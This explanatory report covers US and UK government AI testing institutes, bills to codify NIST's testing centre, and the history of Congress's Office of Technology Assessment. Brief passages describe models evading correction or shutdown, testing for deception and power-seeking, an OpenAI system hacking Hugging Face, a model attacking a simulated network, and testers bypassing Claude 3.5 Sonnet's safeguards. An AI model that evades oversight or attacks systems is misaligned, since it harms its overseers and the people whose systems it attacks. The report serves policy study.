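# Government-funded standards and evaluation institutes as support for legislative oversight of AI

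## Lawmakers, technical advice and the public bodies that test AI

Government-funded standards and evaluation institutes write agreed methods for measuring artificial intelligence, test AI models, and research how to test them. The United States has one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Both belong to the executive branch and serve it first. But legislatures face many of the questions these institutes study, and few members or staff can judge the technology themselves. People who think lawmakers need help disagree about what kind of public body could provide it.

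### What oversight requires lawmakers to know

Legislative oversight, in the broad sense, means making law, granting money, and checking what the executive and regulated companies do. AI raises technical questions in each of these tasks.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing the most advanced models. Members voting on such a bill may have to decide whether any model is dangerous enough to justify giving an agency the power to block it. To judge the GUARD Act, which would require age verification for chatbot users, they need to know whether a company can tell a fifteen-year-old from an adult without collecting everyone's identity documents. State legislators face such technical questions in even more bills. They introduced 1,346 bills governing AI across 48 states in 2026, according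 to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

Congress first authorises federal spending up to a certain sum and then appropriates the money in a separate law. At either step members have to estimate costs, which for a testing office depend on how many specialists and how much computing power it needs to examine a model properly. Members also need to know whether the AI that agencies buy does what the seller promises. NIST says its testing centre has an agreement to support the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing arm, with evaluations at the point of purchase.

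Checking the executive can be harder, because the executive holds the evidence. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, the order requires the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of advanced models, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Judging whether that threshold is sensible requires knowledge of test design, so a committee without a security-cleared technical adviser can do little except accept the agencies' judgement.

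Lawmakers can do some checking without technical training. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department about reports that the White House had ousted two of the testing centre's leaders, and requested the justification by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). Any member of Congress could have judged the answer.

### Frontier models and the risks at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify keeps changing. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the NIST centre CAISI, put its overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. A law that defines frontier models by a fixed score will therefore cover more developers every few months unless someone keeps raising the threshold. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight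 model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own machines and get round its safeguards, and a power to block domestic releases would not prevent this.

Three risks dominate the debate.

- Cyberattack: a model could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, or carry an attack through a whole network by itself, for people who lack the skill to do so.
- Biological weapons: a model could guide someone with little training through the steps of obtaining, making or releasing a pathogen.
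- Loss of human control: a model could pursue aims that nobody gave it and evade the attempts of its developers to correct it or shut it down.

President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), already named all three risks in its definition of the models of greatest concern. Cyberattack has since become the most pressing in practice. UK AISI reports that two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing.

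### Standards, evaluations and research

A standard is an agreed written method or requirement, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. On 24 November 2026 the centre at NIST published a draft guideline, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains at a task from an AI model's help. ("SI" is the administration's new abbreviation for AI.) The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. If developers and governments measure uplift in the same way, a committee will be able to compare companies' figures.

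An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or will do when pushed. In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings four days before the company was due to release the weights. In one test, the model attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

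Kimi K3 also completed the full attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A committee can use this finding, although the simulation had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

Research here means studying how reliable such numbers are. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in ten attempts is consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from under 2% to over 40%. The NIST report AI 800-3, which addresses problems of this type, argues that evaluations of language models are more statistically valid when evaluators analyse their results with an explicit statistical model instead of simply reporting a score. Few lawmakers will read such a paper, but it is indirectly useful to them because it affects how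 far they can rely on later evaluations.

### Who informs Congress now

Members of Congress rely first on their office and committee staff. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff keep coming to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. He sees a general shortage of technical talent that is worse on the right.

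Congressional staff are supported by agencies that Congress created for itself. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, writes background reports and answers members' questions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch. Since 2019 it has also had a technology assessment team, which produces studies for lawmakers on a technology's likely effects and the policy choices it raises. Congress had a separate agency for such studies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), from 1972 to 1995.

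Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute points out that Congress has a more demanding job than a parliament does, because it has to write the laws itself. In parliamentary systems, legislators can rely on civil servants in the executive, who do much of the work of developing policy.

Companies fill much of the gap with briefings. They know the technology better than almost anyone else, but their messages tend to fit their interests. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which employs many people who understand chips but whose revenue depends on the rules governing chip sales. Lobbying totals give a rough idea of the effort. According to Transformer's account of regulatory disclosures, Meta spent $26 million in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million between them. The figures for Meta and Google cover all their lobbying, so they overstate the spending on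 AI, and none of the totals measures how often a briefing changed a vote.

Outside fellowships are the other main source of technical advice. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI runs an annual boot camp for congressional staff.

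Critics say that such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar generally approves of them, particularly when they persuade skilled people to stay in government, but he asks why the legislative branch borrows expertise from the private sector "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

### The US centre and its three names

The federal testing office at NIST has changed its name twice in three years.

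- 1 November 2023: the US AI Safety Institute. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reported. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) gave it the mission of leading the government's efforts on "AI safety and trust", particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. It was also to help develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to support the duties that Biden's order had given the department that week.
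- 3 June 2025: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change by complaining, in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre became industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its list of tasks included voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, comparisons of American systems with those of adversaries, and resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.
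- Autumn 2026: the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name followed an executive order of 29 September, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". President Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and the White House objected that the old term implies that the tools merely copy human thinking, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

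The latest change mostly affects vocabulary. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and applies the new terms to it, but also gives the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. The mission statement on the page for NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

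Observers disagreed about the 2025 change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the same core mission under a new name, in a statement that appears in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Testing remained in the mission texts, which supports Carson. But the work on authenticating AI-generated content disappeared and commercial and diplomatic aims were added, which supports Carvao's view that the purpose changed. The US Department of Commerce also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and its examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of human control.

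The centre has had to rely on developers' consent under all three of its names. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. Its news page lists only a handful, mostly of Chinese models.

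### How an institute's work can reach lawmakers

There are five routes from a testing institute to a legislature, and they differ in who can close them.

1. Published findings are open to every member at once. The assessment of GLM-5.2 runs to 21 pages and begins with a summary that a generalist can follow. An administration can also stop publication, as officials reportedly did for a time in June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*; Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish.
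2. Congress can require reports by statute, on a subject and by a date that it chooses. A president can impose a similar deadline by order, as with the 60 days for Kratsios, but a president can also withdraw it.
3. Institute staff can testify at a public hearing or brief members in private. For results from a classified benchmark, a closed briefing may be the only way in.
4. A statute can cite a standard. If a law tells developers to measure uplift by NIST's method, Congress does not have to write the method, and a voluntary document becomes an obligation. Whoever revises the standard then revises part of the law.
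5. An institute can lend staff. An evaluator who spends a year with a committee can read a bill while there is still time to change it, and knows things about the tests that never reached print. That person also expects to go back to an employer in the executive, which the committee is supposed to be checking.

### Three views and what divides them

Some of those who want better advice for Congress would establish the existing office in statute, since it now rests only on an executive decision, and would leave testing voluntary. Others want the experts on the legislature's own payroll, in a revived OTA or a larger team at GAO, so that members can set the questions and see all of the answers. A third group thinks advice is not enough and wants mandatory testing, carried out either by government evaluators or by independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that a government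 licenses or registers to check frontier developers. Congress could adopt more than one of these proposals at once, but they compete for the same few specialists and the same political attention.

The choice between them depends on four questions. Can a public institute get enough funding and hire the people it needs when AI companies are competing for them? Who controls the institute, and can it publish results they dislike? Do its tests measure danger well enough to base a law on them? Do lawmakers use expert advice when they have it?

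## The case for a permanent, voluntary testing centre inside the executive

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-led the House's bipartisan task force on AI, wants Congress to write the testing centre at NIST into law without giving it power to regulate. He announced his plan at a House hearing early in 2026, where he said it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to start another agency, MeriTalk reported. He said the centre had kept many of the same functions under two presidents and needed a long-term mission. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the hearing he agreed.

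### Why supporters want a centre without enforcement powers

Developers hold much of the evidence about their new models. A developer that shows an unreleased model to a regulator may be providing grounds for a fine or a ban, so it has reason to share as little as possible. A centre that cannot punish developers is more likely to see the model early.

Mark MacCarthy makes this case in *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (Brookings, 2025). He argues that companies rushing to release a model can neglect its protections, and that the best remedy is a voluntary testing institution that tells them and the public what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. He thinks only a government agency can bring companies, academics and officials together to agree on which risks matter and how to measure them. He cites facial recognition as his precedent: since 2017, NIST has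 tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, which lets buyers compare products.

The comparison holds only in part. A facial recognition company has an obvious reason to submit its algorithm, because a good ranking helps sell it. A frontier developer can also gain from a test that finds its safeguards strong, and MacCarthy expects business customers to avoid untrustworthy models. But a finding that a model gives useful help to bioterrorists would not attract customers, so the companies with the most worrying models may have the least reason to take part.

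With a shared centre, the government would also need fewer specialists. Obernolte describes the centre's evaluations as part of a "regulatory toolbox" for sectoral regulators, the agencies that each supervise one industry. A medical regulator, a banking supervisor and a congressional committee could all use the same testers instead of each building a team. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's paper published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger centre of this kind. Its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council. The centre would report to Congress every year on its performance and the risks it had assessed, and GAO would review it after three years.

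Large developers have supported a permanent centre too. In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation organised a letter asking Congress to establish the institute in statute. More than 60 companies, universities and non-profits signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

Supporters agree less about what the centre should do. Kratsios told the hearing that the centre should concentrate on standards, which he called "what NIST is really good at", while Obernolte called its model evaluations essential. MacCarthy dismisses the risk of AI destroying humanity as "speculative and distracting", but the Federation of American Scientists' memo calls for the centre to test models for deception and power-seeking. A statute could satisfy everyone by leaving the choice of risks to the director, but a new director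 could then end testing that lawmakers had come to rely on.

### How a voluntary testing agreement works

The centre and a developer first sign a memorandum of understanding, which records what each side intends to do and usually carries no penalty for backing out. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, Chris Fall, then the centre's new director, said such collaborations "help us scale our work in the public interest", MeriTalk reported. The administration did not disclose the detailed terms.

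The developer then provides access. Under the 2024 agreements, the institute was to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The 2026 agreements also cover both periods, and developers may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions matter because the public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests. If testers see only the public version, they may be unable to tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the knowledge or that it declined to answer. If it declined, someone who later finds a way round the refusals could still get the knowledge.

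The centre could run many tests by sending the model requests and reading its replies. Other tests require the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, and for these the centre would have to run the model on its own machines. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a foreign government might try to steal the weights from those machines, so its memo proposes a highly secure computing facility disconnected from outside networks. The facility could be modest, since outside researchers have suggested that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for evaluation, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

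The centre oversees TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that brings other departments into the testing. Developers get the results as feedback. In 2024 the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawmakers and the public see only what the centre publishes. In November 2024 it published an evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyber abilities, software development and the strength of the safeguards. The testers got round the safeguards with publicly known methods and obtained answers the model should have refused to give. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December, thirteen days after the full model was publicly released. Even when a model is tested before release, then, Congress may not learn anything until afterwards.

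A company can refuse at every stage. It can decline to sign an agreement, hold back a particular model, supply only the version with safeguards, or release the model before the testers have finished. Because the agreement's terms are secret, a committee cannot tell whether a company that held back a model has broken them.

### The June 2026 order on pre-release review

Executive Order 14409 created a second voluntary route in June 2026, in which the security agencies play the leading role. The White House described a process with three steps.

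1. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development passes the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

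The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may itself come well before the public one. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in industry had pushed for 14. The lobbying firm's comparison also shows that the final version added the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to the officials the agencies must consult. NIST is thus consulted on the design of the process but does not decide which models it covers. Supporters of a single centre wanted to keep scarce experts in one place, but the order moves some of the most sensitive testing elsewhere.

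The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but lawyers doubted that the process would feel optional. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary in form but pointed to the substantial machinery behind it, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) warned developers that taking part might become an industry norm. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system.

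Outsiders have had little way to settle the point. The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October. He could not establish which models it covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. If it did, joint testing with Britain would suffer.

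### The September 2026 pact

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to run "robust internal controls" meant to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, and to keep it from hacking into other systems. Each company would also engage an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports from internal and external auditors, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

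Under the pact, unlike a testing agreement, the companies engage the auditors, and the reports go to the companies' own directors. The participants also differ. Meta signed the pact but was not among the five developers with announced testing agreements in May, while Microsoft had an agreement but did not sign the pact.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody had announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The President also plans a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Some of the promised measures were already company practice, or repeated earlier promises. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was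 sceptical of placing "so much faith in self-policing". His colleague Shri Narayanan saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with room to innovate. The accord allows for later legislation by Congress, since it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

### How a voluntary standard becomes law

The most important voluntary standard cited in AI laws is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. Federal law does not require private companies to follow it. The framework sets out four kinds of work for an organisation that builds or uses AI: governing (deciding who is responsible), mapping (identifying what could go wrong and for whom), measuring the risks, and managing them. It also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness "with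 harmful bias managed".

Some state laws give companies a reason to follow the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as deliberately inciting people to harm themselves. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of the NIST framework's generative AI profile or with another recognised framework.

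Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination went further. As passed, it required companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to run a risk management programme, and made the latest version of the NIST framework one of the criteria for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company that found and fixed a violation could also cite compliance with the framework in its defence. The act has faced more obstacles than the Texan one. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, xAI sued to overturn it, and the US Department of Justice intervened, as Pillsbury (2026) reported.

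Few state legislatures have the staff to define good risk management themselves, and companies that operate in several states can build one programme instead of several. But both states referred to the newest version, so a federal agency can change the effect of a state law without a vote in either state's legislature.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Such an edit might matter little in Texas, which uses the NIST material in a law about several kinds of misuse. But Colorado relied on the framework in legislation against discrimination, and a president could order NIST to rewrite how the framework treats bias.

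A legislature can protect itself by citing a specific version by date, but then it has to amend the law to adopt later versions. Colorado instead allowed its attorney general to designate a different framework. Neither safeguard addresses the fact that NIST wrote the framework as guidance, with no pass mark. If a company claims to comply "substantially", a court may have to decide what that means.

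### The bills to codify the centre

Three bills from 2026 would give the centre a basis in law. They are Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026); the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), sponsored by Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat; and the much broader *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, included a section on the centre. All three keep testing voluntary and give the centre no new enforcement power.

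| | Obernolte | Young and Cantwell | Lieu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Evaluate frontier systems for threats to national and economic security | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Advance the science of measuring AI reliability, security and safety |
| Information from companies | Not public without the company's consent; no government may use it to regulate the company's related activity | Only the company and the centre may see what the company marks confidential | No agency may use it to regulate the company |
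| Publication | Director may publish evaluations | Director may release aggregated information that identifies nobody | No specific rule on evaluations |
| Regular report to Congress | Yearly: budget, goals, staffing gaps, foreign competition, new capabilities that affect security | Yearly: what the centre's consortium of outside members contributed | Yearly: budget, goals and measures of progress |
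| End date | Five years after enactment | None for the centre | Six years after enactment |

Obernolte's bill has the most detailed instructions for frontier testing. The director would set up a process for agreements with developers, carry out classified and unclassified evaluations, compare American models with those of foreign adversaries, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. Within 180 days the director would have to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system" and could update it later, so Congress would not have to amend the law to keep the definition current. The director would have to consult developers before publishing any standard.

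The Senate bill is closer to Kratsios's preference for standards. Its 17 functions range from cyber defence to a list of occupations for which workers need training. It would restore the work on labelling and authenticating AI-generated content that the Commerce Department dropped from the centre's mission in 2025. It would also set up a separate testing programme with the Department of Energy, to which developers could volunteer their models, and require a report to Congress on how well that programme had worked after three years. Only Lieu's bill has the stated purpose of improving understanding among state and local governments, where most AI bills now originate. It would also give staff and outsiders an anonymous way to report breaches of scientific integrity.

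Obernolte's bill also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the centre out of NIST. The options are to transfer it to another agency of the Commerce Department or make it an agency in its own right, and both would leave it inside the department. The Secretary may also recommend further powers and funding. If the Secretary carries out the study, the House Science and Senate Commerce committees must receive it within 30 days.

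The same two committees would receive the bill's annual report. Its section on new capabilities could be very useful, because the Secretary must cover abilities that AI is plausibly about to acquire as well as those it already has. But no bill requires a list of the developers that signed agreements, the models they withheld or the warnings they ignored. The consent rules also make it easier to report on foreign models. The centre can test an open-weight Chinese model and publish the results without the developer's permission. Publishing an evaluation that reveals an American company's information would require that company's permission as well as the director's decision.

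The Senate bill's confidentiality rule is the most restrictive for lawmakers. Freedom of information law does not entitle agencies to withhold material from Congress, so an exemption from that law leaves committees free to request it. But the Senate bill also allows only the company and the centre to see material that the company has marked confidential. Read literally, this rule excludes the committees responsible for overseeing the centre.

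The House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members put off deciding how much money the centre needs, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially recruited experts. None of the three bills has become law, and neither has the Great American AI Act, which would codify the centre as part of a larger framework. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose support matters for a floor vote, discouraged hopes of quick action in September. He told reporters that progress in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the House AI task force's earlier report, Duball wrote. Obernolte's effort to codify the centre builds on that task force's recommendations.

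Neither House bill would make the centre permanent, even if enacted. Obernolte's would authorise money for six fiscal years but end the centre's legal basis after five years. A fixed end date forces Congress to review the centre, which has some value for oversight, but it also lets opponents close the centre simply by not renewing it.

### If nobody has to cooperate

The main objection to this model is that a developer can ignore the centre without legal penalty. Testers who got round the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could report the weakness but could not order Anthropic to fix it. In a more serious case, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and executives had pressed for faster testing, according to New York Times reporting that Duball summarises. OpenAI had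 had a testing agreement with the government since 2024, but the agreement gave the centre no authority to insist on better checks.

Supporters can answer that companies do cooperate. The number of developers with agreements rose from two to five, and the first two agreements survived changes in both the administration and the centre's mission. Test results can also have consequences without an order from the centre. A federal buyer can choose another product, a state can cite the standard in its law, and a member of Congress can ask an executive at a hearing why the company released a model despite a warning. A centre that reports reliably would be a large improvement for a legislature that mostly lacks information, even if the centre had no power to compel anyone.

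That answer depends on lawmakers seeing the results, and on companies continuing to take part when a test might embarrass them. The five signatories joined in an easy period, which doesn't prove that they would continue in a harder one. Release is also a poor trigger for testing, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months without offering it to anyone else. Congress could partly address these problems by requiring the annual report to name the models that each developer submitted or withheld, so that members would know about refusals even though they would still be lawful.

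Some supporters accept that voluntary testing may be only a first stage. The Federation of American Scientists asks the White House to study whether the centre needs the power to demand documents or access to models. Obernolte himself introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, which includes independent audits and incident reporting for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A voluntary centre could develop the tests that such a law would need. But companies were willing to share information because of a promise that nobody would use it to regulate them, and that promise would be harder to keep once the same government had rules to enforce.

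## The case for experts who work for the legislature itself

The staff of the centre at NIST will work for the executive, however well Congress designs the centre. A committee that asks them whether the administration handled a dangerous model sensibly is asking them to judge their superiors. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation think Congress needs its own technical advisers, and in 2018 they proposed rebuilding a version of OTA. Kosar told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told".

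### Why the adviser's employer matters

The case for giving a legislature its own experts is older than AI. As federal research spending climbed in the 1960s, the committees overseeing it relied on expert witnesses from the executive branch, as Kate Kohn recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). Those witnesses often ran the programmes they described. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Representative Charles Mosher told the House in 1972 that the agencies' expertise left Congress "outmanned and outgunned".

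The same conflict arises over AI. Security agencies set the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model" under the June 2026 order, and the same agencies would explain it to any committee that asked. The companies' advice has a different bias. Kohn describes lobbyists for the large developers offering draft bills to members, including one that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member reading that clause needs someone other than a company that wants it in law to explain whether any test could establish such a risk before the harm occurred.

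Congress has made expensive mistakes on technical subjects. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a 2009 law that put $30 billion into digital medical records without settling how hospitals would transfer them to one another. In 2016 legislators drafted a bill that would in effect have banned end-to-end encryption, which protects messages from hackers. Better advice might not have changed either text, since both also had political causes. But in a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, 81% called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important", and only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had.

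### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to get early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), its founders designed it to serve committees. A committee's chair could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not.

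The board had twelve voting members, six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with every new Congress. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove the director early. A separate council, made up of ten outside experts and the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, advised the board.

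Once the board approved a request, OTA's staff assembled a panel for the study. Erica Goldman, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), stresses that the panels brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed. OTA also hired contractors, often at the start, to help define the question and supply knowledge its staff lacked. The finished report went to the committee that had asked for it, and OTA could publish it unless national security law forbade that or the board decided to withhold it.

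OTA's reports set out the advantages and drawbacks of each option without recommending one. In 2006, Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explained the value of this by comparing OTA with the National Academies, the private non-profit bodies that advise the government on science. The Academies usually bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do, but many members of Congress would rather have a trustworthy account of their choices and decide for themselves.

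OTA produced about 750 publications in 23 years, or roughly 33 a year, but these included background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. For most of its last decade, the law capped its staff at 143, and contractors supplemented them. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, which Transformer converts to about $45 million today. Graves thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. He adds that it could not simply copy the old design, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s.

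### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising smaller government. Cutting Congress's own budget was an easy way for Speaker Newt Gingrich's party to show that the promise was sincere. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the Office of Technology Assessment's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an account from the time.

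Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the legislature's budget, called the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) "legislative rightsizing", but conceded in the same debate that it had done a good job. Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have moved most of OTA's analysts to the Congressional Research Service and cut OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million. Senate appropriators objected that a merger would harm the Research Service, whose methods and management were quite different, and the transfer never became law. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, according to its farewell publication, *The OTA Legacy*.

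Congress withdrew the money but did not repeal the 1972 act. It could therefore reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new board.

### Slowness, duplication and bias

Critics made three main charges, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The most common complaint about OTA, from supporters as well as opponents, was that it was slow. Defining a study, gathering opinions and completing peer review could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after the decision. OTA's defenders point out that its analysts also testified, briefed members and wrote short memoranda while a study was under way, which weakens the complaint but doesn't refute it. The problem would be worse for AI, because a study of what the best models can do would describe obsolete models by the time it appeared, though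 a study of how to assign liability for a model's actions would stay useful longer.

The charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work looks weaker now than it did in 1995. Packard told the House that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could "do the same thing as OTA". But GAO mostly examined existing programmes, the Research Service answered members' questions quickly, and neither routinely did long technical studies of what might come next. The gap left by OTA's closure is better evidence than anything in the debate that other agencies had not been doing its work. Congress turned to the National Academies more often for a while, then fell back to its earlier level. GAO published no technology assessment until 2002 and only 16 between then and 2019.

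Bias is harder to judge. In its first years, OTA gave critics good reason to worry. Board members had their own aides working inside the agency, and by 1977 a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over. The founding director and the board's Republican vice-chair had both quit. The board then gave up its role in hiring staff and choosing panels. John Gibbons took over as director in 1979 and tried to keep the agency out of partisan disputes.

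In 1984 OTA released a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan and of disclosing highly sensitive information, and scientists at the missile defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. Gibbons had three analysts review it, and they advised him to stand by it. Heritage replied in a paper of its own that the three were themselves unsympathetic to missile defence. But in the same paper Heritage said that OTA's quality controls were as careful as those of its sister agencies and that Congress needed analysis independent of industry and the executive.

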